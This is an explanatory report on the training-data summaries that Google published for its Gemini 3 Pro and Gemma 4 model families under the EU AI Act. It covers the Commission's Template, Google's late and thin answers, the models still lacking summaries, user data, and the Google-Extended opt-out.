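# Google's Public Summaries of Training Data for Gemini Models under the EU AI Act

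## What does EU law require Google to publish about training data?

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, dated 2 July 2026, is a European Commission form that Google filled in to describe the data used to train the Gemini 3 Pro family of AI models. A second Google document with the same title, dated 31 July, covers Gemma 4, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. European Union law requires Google to publish both.

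The obligation comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of the Act deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Google names Google Ireland Limited as the provider on both forms.

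The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a provider to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Only the last duty, in Article 53(1)(d), requires public disclosure. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risks, but they must still publish the summary.

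The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". It comes closest in Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Under that recital, a Summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. For example, a provider might list the main data collections it used and describe its other sources in prose.

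The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how providers should meet this requirement. The Template is the form, and the Notice explains how to fill it in. The Commission interprets "comprehensive" to mean that a Summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment, and every source, whether or not copyright protects it. A Summary doesn't cover documents that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model learns from them. Providers don't have to list individual works, because a Summary need not be "technically detailed". A novelist can therefore at best infer whether a model was trained on a particular book, for instance from the name of a public dataset known to contain it.

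The European Commission has copyright holders in mind first. Its *General FAQ* on the Template says the Summary should give them a better idea of which kinds of content a provider used and how far it respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works. People whose personal data may be in the training set can see in one place whether a provider scraped the web or drew on its users' activity, though the Summary does not replace the notices that data protection law requires. Researchers can use the Summary to assess a model's limitations and risks. The Notice also mentions companies that build on a model and need to judge how diverse its data are, as well as users and competitors who want to know whether a provider trained on their data or on the output of their models.

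### The three parts of the Template

Providers must use the Template. The Commission prepared it after a 2024 consultation that drew more than 430 responses, and published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect.

The first part, general information, identifies the provider and the models and gives the date each model reached the EU market. The provider then ticks the modalities (kinds of data) in the training set and one of three size bands for each. Text is measured in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model processes.

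| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Image | Under 1 million images | 1 million to 1 billion images | Over 1 billion images |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

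These bands are very wide. The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, and the highest has no upper limit, so a provider that trained on 11 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 100 trillion. Providers estimate the size after pre-processing, add all sources together, and may leave out datasets that keep changing. They also describe the types of content in each modality and the languages covered, and give the date they last collected data.

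The second part lists the data sources in six sections, and the amount of detail required varies considerably between them.

Section 2.1 covers public datasets, which the Template defines as collections that a third party compiled and that anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link to every "large" one. A dataset is large if, in any one modality, it exceeds 3% of the size of all the public datasets used for that modality. A dataset may therefore have to be named even if it is a tiny fraction of the whole training set. At most 33 datasets per modality can exceed the threshold. Smaller datasets need only a general description, but a provider may not split a dataset to bring it under 3%.

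Section 2.2 covers private datasets from third parties. If the provider has commercial licences from rightsholders or their representatives, it answers yes and ticks the modalities the licensed data covers. The Commission does not require it to name the licensors or disclose prices or quantities. For other private datasets, such as those from data intermediaries, the provider names the main ones if they are publicly known and describes the others in general terms.

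The most demanding questions are in Section 2.3, which covers material that the provider, or someone acting for it, collected online. The provider names its crawlers, the programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. It states their purpose, the period of collection and the kinds of sites they visited. It also explains how they handle paywalls, captchas and robots.txt files, in which site owners tell crawlers what they may fetch. The provider then lists the top 10% of all the domains it scraped, measured by the size of the content taken from each, in a way that represents every modality. Each domain is given in the form "example.com". Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

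Two features of this rule limit what the list can reveal. First, the law firm WilmerHale points out in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that the Commission did not specify the unit of "size", which could be file size, token count or something else. File size would rank video sites higher, while a token count could favour sites with a lot of text. Second, the Template treats snapshots of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, as public datasets, which belong in Section 2.1. A website whose pages reached a model only through Common Crawl therefore need not appear on the domain list, however much of its content the provider used.

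For domains outside the top 10%, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain and used its content for training. A provider that declines does not breach the Template.

Section 2.4 covers user data. The provider says whether it trained on people's interactions with its AI models, and whether it trained on data from its other services, including mail, social media and content platforms. If it did, it describes the services in general terms and ticks boxes for the data's modalities. Section 2.5 covers synthetic data, which is training data generated by another AI model. This includes distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. The provider names any general-purpose models on the market that it used to generate the data. It must also give information about other models it used, including its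 own unreleased ones, and where necessary a general description of those models' training data. Without that last requirement, a provider could train an internal model on undisclosed data and report only that model's output. Section 2.6 covers any other data, such as books the provider digitised itself or data it paid people to label.

The third part of the Template covers data processing. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but rightsholders can opt their works out of it. The provider describes the measures it took to respect these opt-outs before and during data collection, including the technical protocols it honours. It also describes in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the training data, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised uses of protected works.

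### Trade secrets

Under Recital 107, the Commission should take "due account" of trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission therefore varied the level of detail by source and required specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. It required the most detail for public datasets because they are already public. For scraped data, it required a partial list of domains, reasoning that this would give rightsholders useful information while keeping the document non-technical.

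The Template therefore does not require a provider to disclose the exact mix of its data sources, the individual works it used, the identity of its licensors, or the names of private datasets that are not publicly known. It also does not require a precise explanation of how the provider curates data and trains its models. A Summary can omit these details and still comply with the Template, but it must include a domain list and name any public dataset above the 3% threshold.

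The section on licences requires little detail, on the grounds that the rightsholders concerned are parties to the agreements and so know about them. That is true of a publisher with a licence, at least for its own contract. It is little help to a publisher without one that wants to know whether its competitors are being paid, or to a researcher estimating how much of a model's data came from willing sources. Although the Notice lists researchers among the beneficiaries, the Commission has in effect put commercial confidentiality ahead of their interest. Providers may volunteer more in the optional comment fields.

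### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendment

The duty to publish has applied since 2 August 2025. For a new model, the Summary is due by the day the provider places the model on the EU market. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Offering the provider's own product with the model built in normally counts too. The Summary must be easy to find on the provider's official website and must accompany the model on every public distribution channel.

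Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. If they cannot recover some of the information despite their best efforts, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden, they must state and justify the gaps.

A provider that continues training a model on additional data must update the Summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a materially significant change. WilmerHale notes that the Commission has not defined how much further training triggers an update. One Summary may cover several models if its content would be identical for each. If a later version of a model used different data, its Summary needs only to cover the additional training data and link to the original Summary.

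The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, began enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect. It can check whether a provider has filled in the Template correctly and request corrections, but it will not investigate whether a provider used a specific work. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office expects to keep relying on technical dialogue with companies and to use its formal powers when dialogue falls short. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, notes that the AI Office is already looking into compliance with the Summary duty.

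The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and only after giving it a hearing. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

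The EU amended the AI Act six days before enforcement began, but left Article 53 and the provision on fines unchanged. The deadline for older models is still 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules govern particular uses of AI and are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

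### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission released a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from the Template. The Commission treats the Template and its Notice as the only guidance on Summaries and says that the Code addresses other obligations, such as the copyright policy. A company must publish the same Summary whether or not it signs the Code. The two documents are easy to confuse. TechCentral.ie's *Google signs EU code of conduct for AI*, for example, describes the Code as giving guidelines for summaries of training data.

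Signatories' commitments under the Code include respecting text-and-data-mining opt-outs, and providers state in the Template whether they have signed. Signatories may use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the obligations it covers. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. A recital of the Digital Omnibus clarifies that codes of practice do not create a legal presumption of conformity, but the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

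Google announced on 30 July 2025, six days after the Template appeared, that it would sign the Code of Practice. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that the company would sign in full. Meta had refused to sign, according to Euronews (2025). In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at the parent company Alphabet, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals or "requirements that expose trade secrets" could chill the development and deployment of models in Europe. He did not mention any particular measure in the Code or field of the Template. A year later Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, confirmed that Google had signed in 2025 and announced that it would also sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

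## Which Google models have a summary, and which do not?

Google has published two Summaries, one for the Gemini 3 Pro family and one for the Gemma 4 family. Both appeared months after the models did, although a Summary is due by the day a model reaches the EU market. Outside researchers have found none for more than a dozen other Google models, including the video generator Veo 3.1 and several newer versions of Gemini Flash.

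### From model card to Summary

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro* entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models. At launch, Google published a model card but no Summary. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's design, test results and limitations.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the types of data source in one paragraph: publicly downloadable datasets, data from crawlers, commercially licensed data, user data, synthetic data, and other datasets that Google acquires or generates in its business or obtains from its workforce.

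This list covers every category in the Template except private datasets from third parties other than rightsholders. The card also has a line headed "Model dependencies", the name of a field in the Template. The Commission had published the Template almost four months earlier, so Google probably consulted it when writing the card. But the card doesn't give size bands or name any crawlers, datasets or domains.

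Three weeks after the launch, the European think tank Open Future reported that it had seen no meaningful Summary from Google, OpenAI or Mistral, all of which had signed the Code of Practice. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, quotes the paragraph from Google's card and concludes that it does "not remotely resemble" what the Template requires. Warso and Keller suspected that the companies were delaying because the AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026. They also suggested that developers were reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same public data. If so, their domain lists would be nearly identical and would reveal no trade secrets. This second explanation is a guess that nobody can test until several large providers publish their lists.

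Google still had no Summary in March 2026, and neither did OpenAI or xAI, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The paper, from AIAL and the Mozilla Foundation, reviews five Summaries, mostly from open-source developers such as Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, and argues that if small teams can fill in the form, well-funded laboratories can too. That is a fair answer to complaints about the workload, although a team that trains mainly on open datasets has less to compile and less to lose by naming them.

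Google's two Summaries followed in July 2026, both marked v1. The table shows the delays for three models. The release date for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, and the one for Gemma 4 comes from AI Accountability Lab's evaluation page *Gemma 4* (2026).

| Model | Release | Date on the Summary | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 2 July 2026 | 226 days |
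| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 2 July 2026 | 133 days |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 120 days |

These figures assume that Google released each model in the EU on the same day as elsewhere. On the forms, Google gives only the month it placed each model on the market, November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and April 2026 for Gemma 4. Even counting from the last day of those months, the Summaries were seven and three months late. Google does not explain the delay in either document. It published the Gemini Summary a month before enforcement began and the Gemma Summary two days before, which fits Open Future's suspicion that providers were waiting until they could be fined.

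### Where Google keeps the files

Both Summaries are eight-page PDFs in English. AIAL found the Gemma 4 file on Google's storage site through a link on the company's Transparency Report hub. In *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약*, a post on a Korean developer forum, Park (2026) also traces both files to the Transparency Report site.

Google uses that site for documents that various laws require it to publish. In early 2025, for example, Google's *PDF Download Center* there offered audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and complaint statistics under Indian law. A photographer who wants to know what Gemini was trained on probably would not look there, though a lawyer who follows Google's regulatory filings might.

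A provider should also include the Summary with the model wherever it distributes the model. The Gemini 3 Pro model card lists distribution channels including the Gemini app, Google Cloud, AI Studio and the Gemini API. Gemma 4 is available on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that the lab's researchers found the separate pages where Google, Anthropic and Mistral keep their Summaries only by accident, although they had expected simple searches to turn them up. There is also no central register of Summaries. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) advises providers to mention the Summary wherever they already document a model, for instance in the README file that accompanies downloadable weights. For Google, that would mean adding a link to each model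 card and to the Gemma pages on Hugging Face.

### One Summary for a family of models

Google names seven models in the Gemini 3 Pro family besides Gemini 3 Pro itself. Two are image generators, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image. The other five are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google states that each is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the individual model cards for details. Google's form for Gemma 4 also covers a family, naming five models of different sizes: E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B A4B and 31B.

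The Notice permits one summary to cover several models if its content would be identical for each model and the provider clearly specifies which models and versions it covers. Google is therefore asserting that the same answers are true of Gemini 3 Pro, an image generator and a low-cost text model.

However, two models trained on different data can pass the test, because it only requires their completed forms to match. The size bands are so wide, and Google's descriptions so general, that a good deal of extra training data would leave every answer unchanged. Differences between the models would be more likely to show if Google listed domains and datasets by name. One Summary can therefore cover more models when a provider's answers are less specific.

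AIAL objects to the practice. In its August post, the AI Accountability Lab argues that Google uses a single document despite significant differences in the models and how it trained them, so that a copyright holder cannot work out which data went into which model. It contrasts Google with Anthropic and Mistral, which have published separate Summaries for models in the same family. Those often reveal differences, including in the date of market placement. (Anthropic does combine some models, such as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.)

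AIAL gives no example of a training difference within the Gemini family, and its objection is stronger for some models than for others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for information about the training dataset, which suggests that the two models share most of their data. The objection is stronger for Gemini 3 Pro Image. Gemini 3 Pro produces only text, according to its model card, while Google Cloud's *Google models* describes the Image model as a high-fidelity image generator. Google must have modified the original model to generate images, and probably used additional data to do so.

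Separate summaries would help only if their contents differed. Google has already published two, for model families it describes as independent of any earlier model, and the AI Accountability Lab found only minimal differences between them.

Google also departs from the Template in two ways that make the coverage unclear. Under the Template, a shared Summary should give the market date of every model it covers, but Google gives only November 2025 for the whole Gemini family. That date cannot be right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026. Google also introduces its list of models with "such as", so the family may include others. Google Cloud offers Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, which is not on the list, and a customer cannot tell from the Summary whether it covers that model.

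### The models on AIAL's missing list

AIAL keeps a list of models that it believes need a Summary but for which it has found none. The list leaves out models whose Summaries are not due until 2027. On 2 December 2026, it included 46 models, 14 of them from Google. Anthropic had the second most, with six.

| Group | Google models listed as missing |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash models | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash Cyber, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash |
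| Image and video generators | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Imagen 4 Fast, Veo 3.1 |
| Robotics models | Gemini Robotics 1.5, Robotics ER 1.5, Robotics ER 1.6, Robotics ER 2 |
| Others | Gemini Omni, DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT |

At least one entry in AIAL's list of missing models looks like a mistake. AIAL lists "Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite", but Google names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the Gemini 3 Pro Summary. AIAL probably did not match the name. If it thought the model needed its own Summary, it would probably also have listed Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google covers in the same way. Without this entry, the list has 13 models, none of which Google names in either Summary.

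The newer Flash models may belong to the Gemini 3 Pro family, although Google has not named them in that family's Summary. If Google based them on Gemini 3 Pro and every answer in the Summary is also true of them, it could cover them by adding their names. DiffusionGemma, which shares part of its name with Gemma 4 26B A4B, may likewise be an unnamed member of the family that the Gemma 4 Summary covers.

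Google could argue that its robotics models are too specialised to count as general-purpose models and so don't require a Summary. That argument is harder to make for Veo and Imagen. Midjourney has published a Summary for its image and video models, and ByteDance has published one for its Seedance video models, so other companies in that business evidently accept the duty or prefer not to contest it.

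The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) calls its analysis preliminary, and its test may be stricter than the Commission's. In August, it wrote about two OpenAI models and acknowledged that a model built on another might not need a separate Summary, but it planned to require one if both models pose systemic risks. The Notice contains no such rule. The list also depends on what AIAL has found, and Google's own two Summaries were hard to locate.

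AIAL had found 39 Summaries by 7 August and 80 by 2 December, but Google's total remained at two. Anthropic had nine and OpenAI seven. The totals are not directly comparable, because Google's two documents name 13 models between them.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash Image

Whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Image needs a Summary now may depend on whether it counts as a new model. Google released this image generator after the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but built it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already on the market and does not need a Summary until 2 August 2027. AIAL lists the image generator as missing one now.

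The argument for an immediate Summary is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image after 2 August 2025, under a separate name and for a different purpose from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The European Commission gives extra time only for models placed on the market before that date. The Summary of a modified model needs to cover only the additional data, so Google would have to describe only the data it used to turn Gemini 2.5 Flash into an image generator. Google could not yet link to a Summary of the original model, but the Template requires that link only "where available".

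Google could argue that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was on the market before the cut-off. It already classes Gemini 3 Pro Image as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family, and the same reasoning would apply here. The Notice requires a provider that trains its own model further to update the Summary, but in this case there is no Summary to update. Under this argument, Google could publish one Summary for the whole 2.5 family in 2027.

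The Commission has not said whether a derived model inherits the later deadline. The argument for an immediate Summary seems somewhat stronger. The extra time was probably meant for training sets assembled before providers knew what they would have to disclose, since the Commission allows providers of older models to leave gaps where they cannot recover information about their data. That reason applies to the data behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, but much less to the data for a modification that Google released after the Template appeared. If the later deadline did carry over, a provider could also keep releasing new models built on an old one until August 2027 without describing any of the data it had added.

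### Gemini 4 and updates to the existing Summaries

AIAL's December page has no Summary for Gemini 4, the generation after Gemini 3, and does not list one as missing. Google must still publish a separate Summary for Gemini 4 once it is on the EU market, unless the answers would be identical to those for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro Summary does not name Gemini 4.

There is also no sign of a second version of the Gemini 3 Pro Summary, and the copy in AIAL's archive is still v1. In that version, Google writes that it "may periodically update models" after their knowledge cut-off of January 2025. If Google has trained any of them on additional data that changes the answers, the six-month rule on updates applies. Counting from the date on v1, the first revision would be due by 2 January 2027.

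## What does the Gemini 3 Pro summary say, field by field?

In the Gemini 3 Pro Summary, Google answers most questions with general descriptions. It names no datasets or websites, although the Template requires providers to name large public datasets and the domains they scraped most heavily. Other gaps come from the Template itself, which, for example, requires very little information about licensed data.

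### General information

| Field | What the Template asks for | Google's answer | Cause of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Name and contact details, plus a representative if the provider is outside the EU | Google Ireland Limited, Dublin | No gap |
| Models | An identifier for each model, with links to documentation | "The Gemini 3 Pro family of models", with seven other members named as examples | Answer: the list is open-ended |
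| Market date | A date for each model | November 2025 | Answer: one date for all |
| Amount of text | One of three size bands | More than 10 trillion tokens | Form: the top band has no ceiling |
| Types of content | A general description for each modality | Brief descriptions of text, images, audio and video | Both: the form accepts generalities, and Google offers little else |
| Latest data collection | Month and year, and whether training continues | A "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025, after which Google "may periodically update models" | Answer: a different date from the one requested |
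| Languages | A description, with a focus on the EU's official languages | "A breadth of languages, including EU official languages" | Mainly answer: no language named |
| Other characteristics | For example regional or demographic features, if readily available | The kinds of data used in pre-training and post-training | Mainly form: it asks only for what is readily available |

*EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, Maynard's dataset comparing published Summaries, shows that Google ticked the highest size band for text. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* notes that this band is open-ended, so it cannot separate 12 trillion tokens from 50 trillion, and that it includes both Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Google could have given a more precise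 figure, but it left every optional comment field in the document blank.

The descriptions of content are partly definitions. Google describes its audio data as recorded and digitised sound, "including speech recordings and sound effects", and its video data as sequences of image frames that may come with audio. The Template suggests examples such as music, podcasts, films, television programmes and social media videos, but Google mentions none of them. This doesn't show that the training data contain no music, because "including" means the list may be incomplete.

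The form asks for the latest date of data collection, but Google's January 2025 date is a knowledge cut-off, which is roughly the date after which a model has little information about the world. Developers often collect more data after that, such as example conversations and people's ratings of a model's answers. Google's answer on synthetic data suggests that it did so here. Google says it used output from publicly available Gemini 3 models, and there were none before November 2025. If that is right, the latest collection date for at least one model in the family is ten months or more after the date on the form.

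Google adds that the mix of languages is "representative of the internet in general", which would mean a lot of English and very little Maltese. The Template doesn't ask for percentages, but a company in Malta that wants to build on Gemini can't even tell from this answer which languages Google considers well covered.

Google refers readers to the individual model cards for details, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro only refer them back to the Gemini 3 Pro card for training data. The Flash card also mistakenly refers to the dataset for Gemini 3 Pro Image when it does so. Neither card describes any data that Google added for the later model.

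### Data sources

| Source | What the Template asks for | Google's answer | Cause of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link for each | Data from sectors such as education, government, law and research | Answer: none named |
| Other public datasets | A general description | A reference back to the general information | Answer: nothing specific to these datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the modalities | Tick boxes only | Form: it asks for no more |
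| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise the modalities, nature and languages of the data | None publicly known; subjects include educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics | Form for the names, answer for the nature and languages |
| Crawler names | Name of each crawler | A link to Google's general list of crawlers | Answer: no indication of which ones gathered training data |
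| Crawler purposes | The purposes of the crawlers | Search indexes, "other product specific crawls" and analysis | Answer: no mention of AI training |
| Crawler behaviour | For example, treatment of robots.txt, paywalls, passwords and captchas | The purposes again, and a link; elsewhere, a statement that common crawlers obey robots.txt | Answer: nothing on paywalls, passwords or captchas |
| Collection period | First and last month | The January 2025 knowledge cut-off | Answer: no start date |
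| Websites crawled | A comprehensive description | Public websites in the same four sectors | Answer: four examples |
| Domains | The top 10% by size of content | The same four sectors | Answer: no domain named |
| User data | A general description of the services that collected it | Google products and services, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps" | Mainly answer: one example |
| Synthetic data from models on the market | Names, with links to their Summaries | "The externally available Gemini 3 family of models" | Answer: unclear which models |
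| Synthetic data from other models | Information about the models, including their training data where necessary | Internal and non-general-purpose models that Google "may use" | Answer: no model described |
| Other data | A narrative description | Datasets from Google's business operations and workforce | Answer: almost no description |

Google describes its public datasets in general terms, so a reader can't tell whether it used Common Crawl. It might have had no large public datasets to name. For example, if it used at least 34 of equal size in each modality, none would exceed the 3% threshold. In that case, though, Google could have written that there were none.

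Google had already disclosed in the model card that it trained on licensed data, so the Summary could add only the modalities. The entry on other private datasets is more informative, because it covers the one category missing from the card. The subjects Google lists suggest that it obtained some of this material to improve the model's reasoning, but Google doesn't say what form the material takes or whether copyright protects it.

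Google's answers fall furthest short of the questions in the section on crawling. Its link leads to a list of crawlers for many of its products. In the Summary, Google describes the crawlers' purpose with nearly the same sentence that opens that page. It then repeats the sentence under crawler behaviour, this time with a doubled word ("are used to to discover").

The Template allows the provider to supply its domain list as a downloadable file, so a long list doesn't have to make the Summary hard to read. It also suggests kinds of website to mention, such as news sites, blogs, forums, social media and streaming platforms. Google mentions none of these, so a newspaper cannot tell from the Summary whether Google scraped its site, or any news site at all.

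### User data and YouTube

Gemini Apps is the only product that Google names as a source of user data. Google does not mention YouTube, Gmail, Google Photos or Google Drive anywhere in the Summary. It mentions Google Search only in connection with crawling and with a feature that lets Gemini consult search results.

Google may still have included YouTube in the training data. The summary gives Gemini Apps only as an example ("such as"), and Google could also have reported YouTube videos as crawled data or as datasets acquired in the course of its business. The form covers content platforms, so if Google trained on data that YouTube collected from its users, it should at least have mentioned a video platform. Google also writes that it uses this data "to train AI models", without saying which ones.

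In Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), "Gemini Apps" includes the chatbot's website and mobile apps, as well as Gemini in Chrome, Maps, Android Auto and Google Messages. Google may also collect information from other services that people use with Gemini, such as their Search or YouTube history, so some data from those services could reach a training set through Gemini Apps.

While a setting called Keep Activity is on, Google can train its models on users' chats, although it excludes audio and Gemini Live recordings by default. It does not train on temporary chats. If a user turns Keep Activity off, Google does not use later chats to improve its models unless the user submits feedback. It can then use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats.

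In the Summary, Google writes that it uses data "pursuant to user consent where legally required". According to the privacy notice, Google relies on consent for audio and Gemini Live recordings but on "legitimate interests" when it uses ordinary chats to improve its models. Legitimate interests are a legal basis under EU data protection law that doesn't require consent, though people may have a right to object. The Summary's wording therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Google asks European users for consent before training on their chats. The notice describes Google's practice in mid-2026, which may differ from its practice when it trained Gemini 3 Pro.

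### Synthetic data from Gemini 3

Google's answer on synthetic data is hard to reconcile with the history of Gemini 3 Pro. Google states that it used "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models" to generate the data. But Gemini 3 Pro was the first model in that family, so no Gemini 3 model was externally available before its release. Google also says it did not build Gemini 3 Pro by modifying an earlier model.

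Perhaps the answer is true only of later models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google could have trained on the output of Gemini 3 Pro. In that case Google should not have used the same answer for the whole family, because under the European Commission's Notice, "the model" refers to each model that shares a Summary. Alternatively, Google may have generated data with unreleased versions of Gemini 3 and called them by their later name. Those versions belong in the next field, which covers models that are not on the market. Google might also have trained Gemini 3 Pro further after its release.

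The Summary does not settle the question. Google does not mention Gemini 2.5, which was on the market before August 2025 and would have been an obvious source. The Template calls for a link to the Summary of the model that generated the data, but Google links to a list of models in its developer documentation.

The next answer is even less informative. Google writes that it "may use fine-tuned versions of internal models" and models that are not general-purpose. It doesn't name them, say whether it used any for Gemini 3 Pro, or describe their training data. The Template requires a description of that data only where necessary, but Google doesn't argue that it was unnecessary here.

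The last category, data from Google's business operations and workforce, is broad enough to include digitised books. Google has scanned millions of library books for Google Books, but it doesn't say in its answer whether it used any of them to train Gemini.

### Opt-outs and Google-Extended

The third part of the form begins with copyright opt-outs. Google had signed the Code of Practice in 2025, so the tick-box question about signing is easy to answer. The provider must then state which opt-out protocols it honoured and, where relevant, which ones third parties honoured when they compiled the datasets it obtained.

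Google names two opt-out controls, robots.txt and its own Google-Extended. It also lists measures unrelated to opt-outs, including deduplication, which removes repeated material, and filtering for safety and quality. Google doesn't say how third parties treated opt-outs, so a publisher whose pages reached Google through someone else's dataset can't tell whether anyone respected its opt-out.

Google-Extended is a name site owners can write in robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, emphasises that it is not a crawler and never appears in a website's visitor logs. Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search, fetches pages as usual, and the rules in robots.txt determine what Google may do with the copies. To opt out completely, the owner adds the line "user-agent: Google-Extended" followed by "disallow: /". The owner can also limit the rule to part of a site, for example to withhold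 current news but leave the archive available.

Google introduced the control in September 2023, after publishers asked for a way to refuse AI uses without disappearing from search results. It covers training and grounding, in which Google supplies web content to a model as it answers a question.

| Use of a site's pages | Does Google-Extended affect it? |
|---|---|
| Training Gemini models for Gemini Apps and Google's cloud platform | Yes |
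| Grounding answers in Gemini Apps and on the cloud platform | Yes |
| Training the models behind AI features in Google Search | Yes, according to Google's help page |
| Appearing in AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-generated answers in Google Search | No |
| Appearing or ranking in ordinary search results | No |

A publisher can therefore opt out through Google-Extended and still find its articles in AI Overview. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* describes a separate setting that keeps a site out of such features. Google is testing this setting with some website owners. It doesn't affect training, so owners who want to limit training of the models behind the search features have to use Google-Extended. The Summary doesn't explain this and mentions only the models that power Gemini Apps and Google's cloud platform.

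Google-Extended applies only to what Google crawls from the copyright holder's own site, so it does not cover copies of an article elsewhere. Copyright holders also cannot use it to remove material from a model that Google has already trained. According to Rijo, Google told the UK's competition regulator that removing content already added to its search AI models was not feasible.

Sites that do not opt out remain available for training. In 2024, the year before Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off, 13.6% of the top 1,000 websites blocked Google-Extended and 35.7% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, according to an Originality.ai count that Rijo cites.

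Google plans to support another opt-out in early 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that the companies support a shared robots.txt entry, which would save site owners from writing separate rules for each AI developer. Google will apply it to grounding in Gemini as well as training. Google added a note about the plan to its crawler documentation on 30 October 2026 (Google, *Changelog*, 2026). The entry is still a draft standard. Google published the Gemini 3 Pro Summary almost four months before announcing support for the entry.

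### Illegal content

The Template suggests blocklists, keyword searches and AI classifiers as measures against illegal content. Google answers that it used safety filtering, and that this "may involve" filtering harmful content, including pornographic or violent material and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse imagery.

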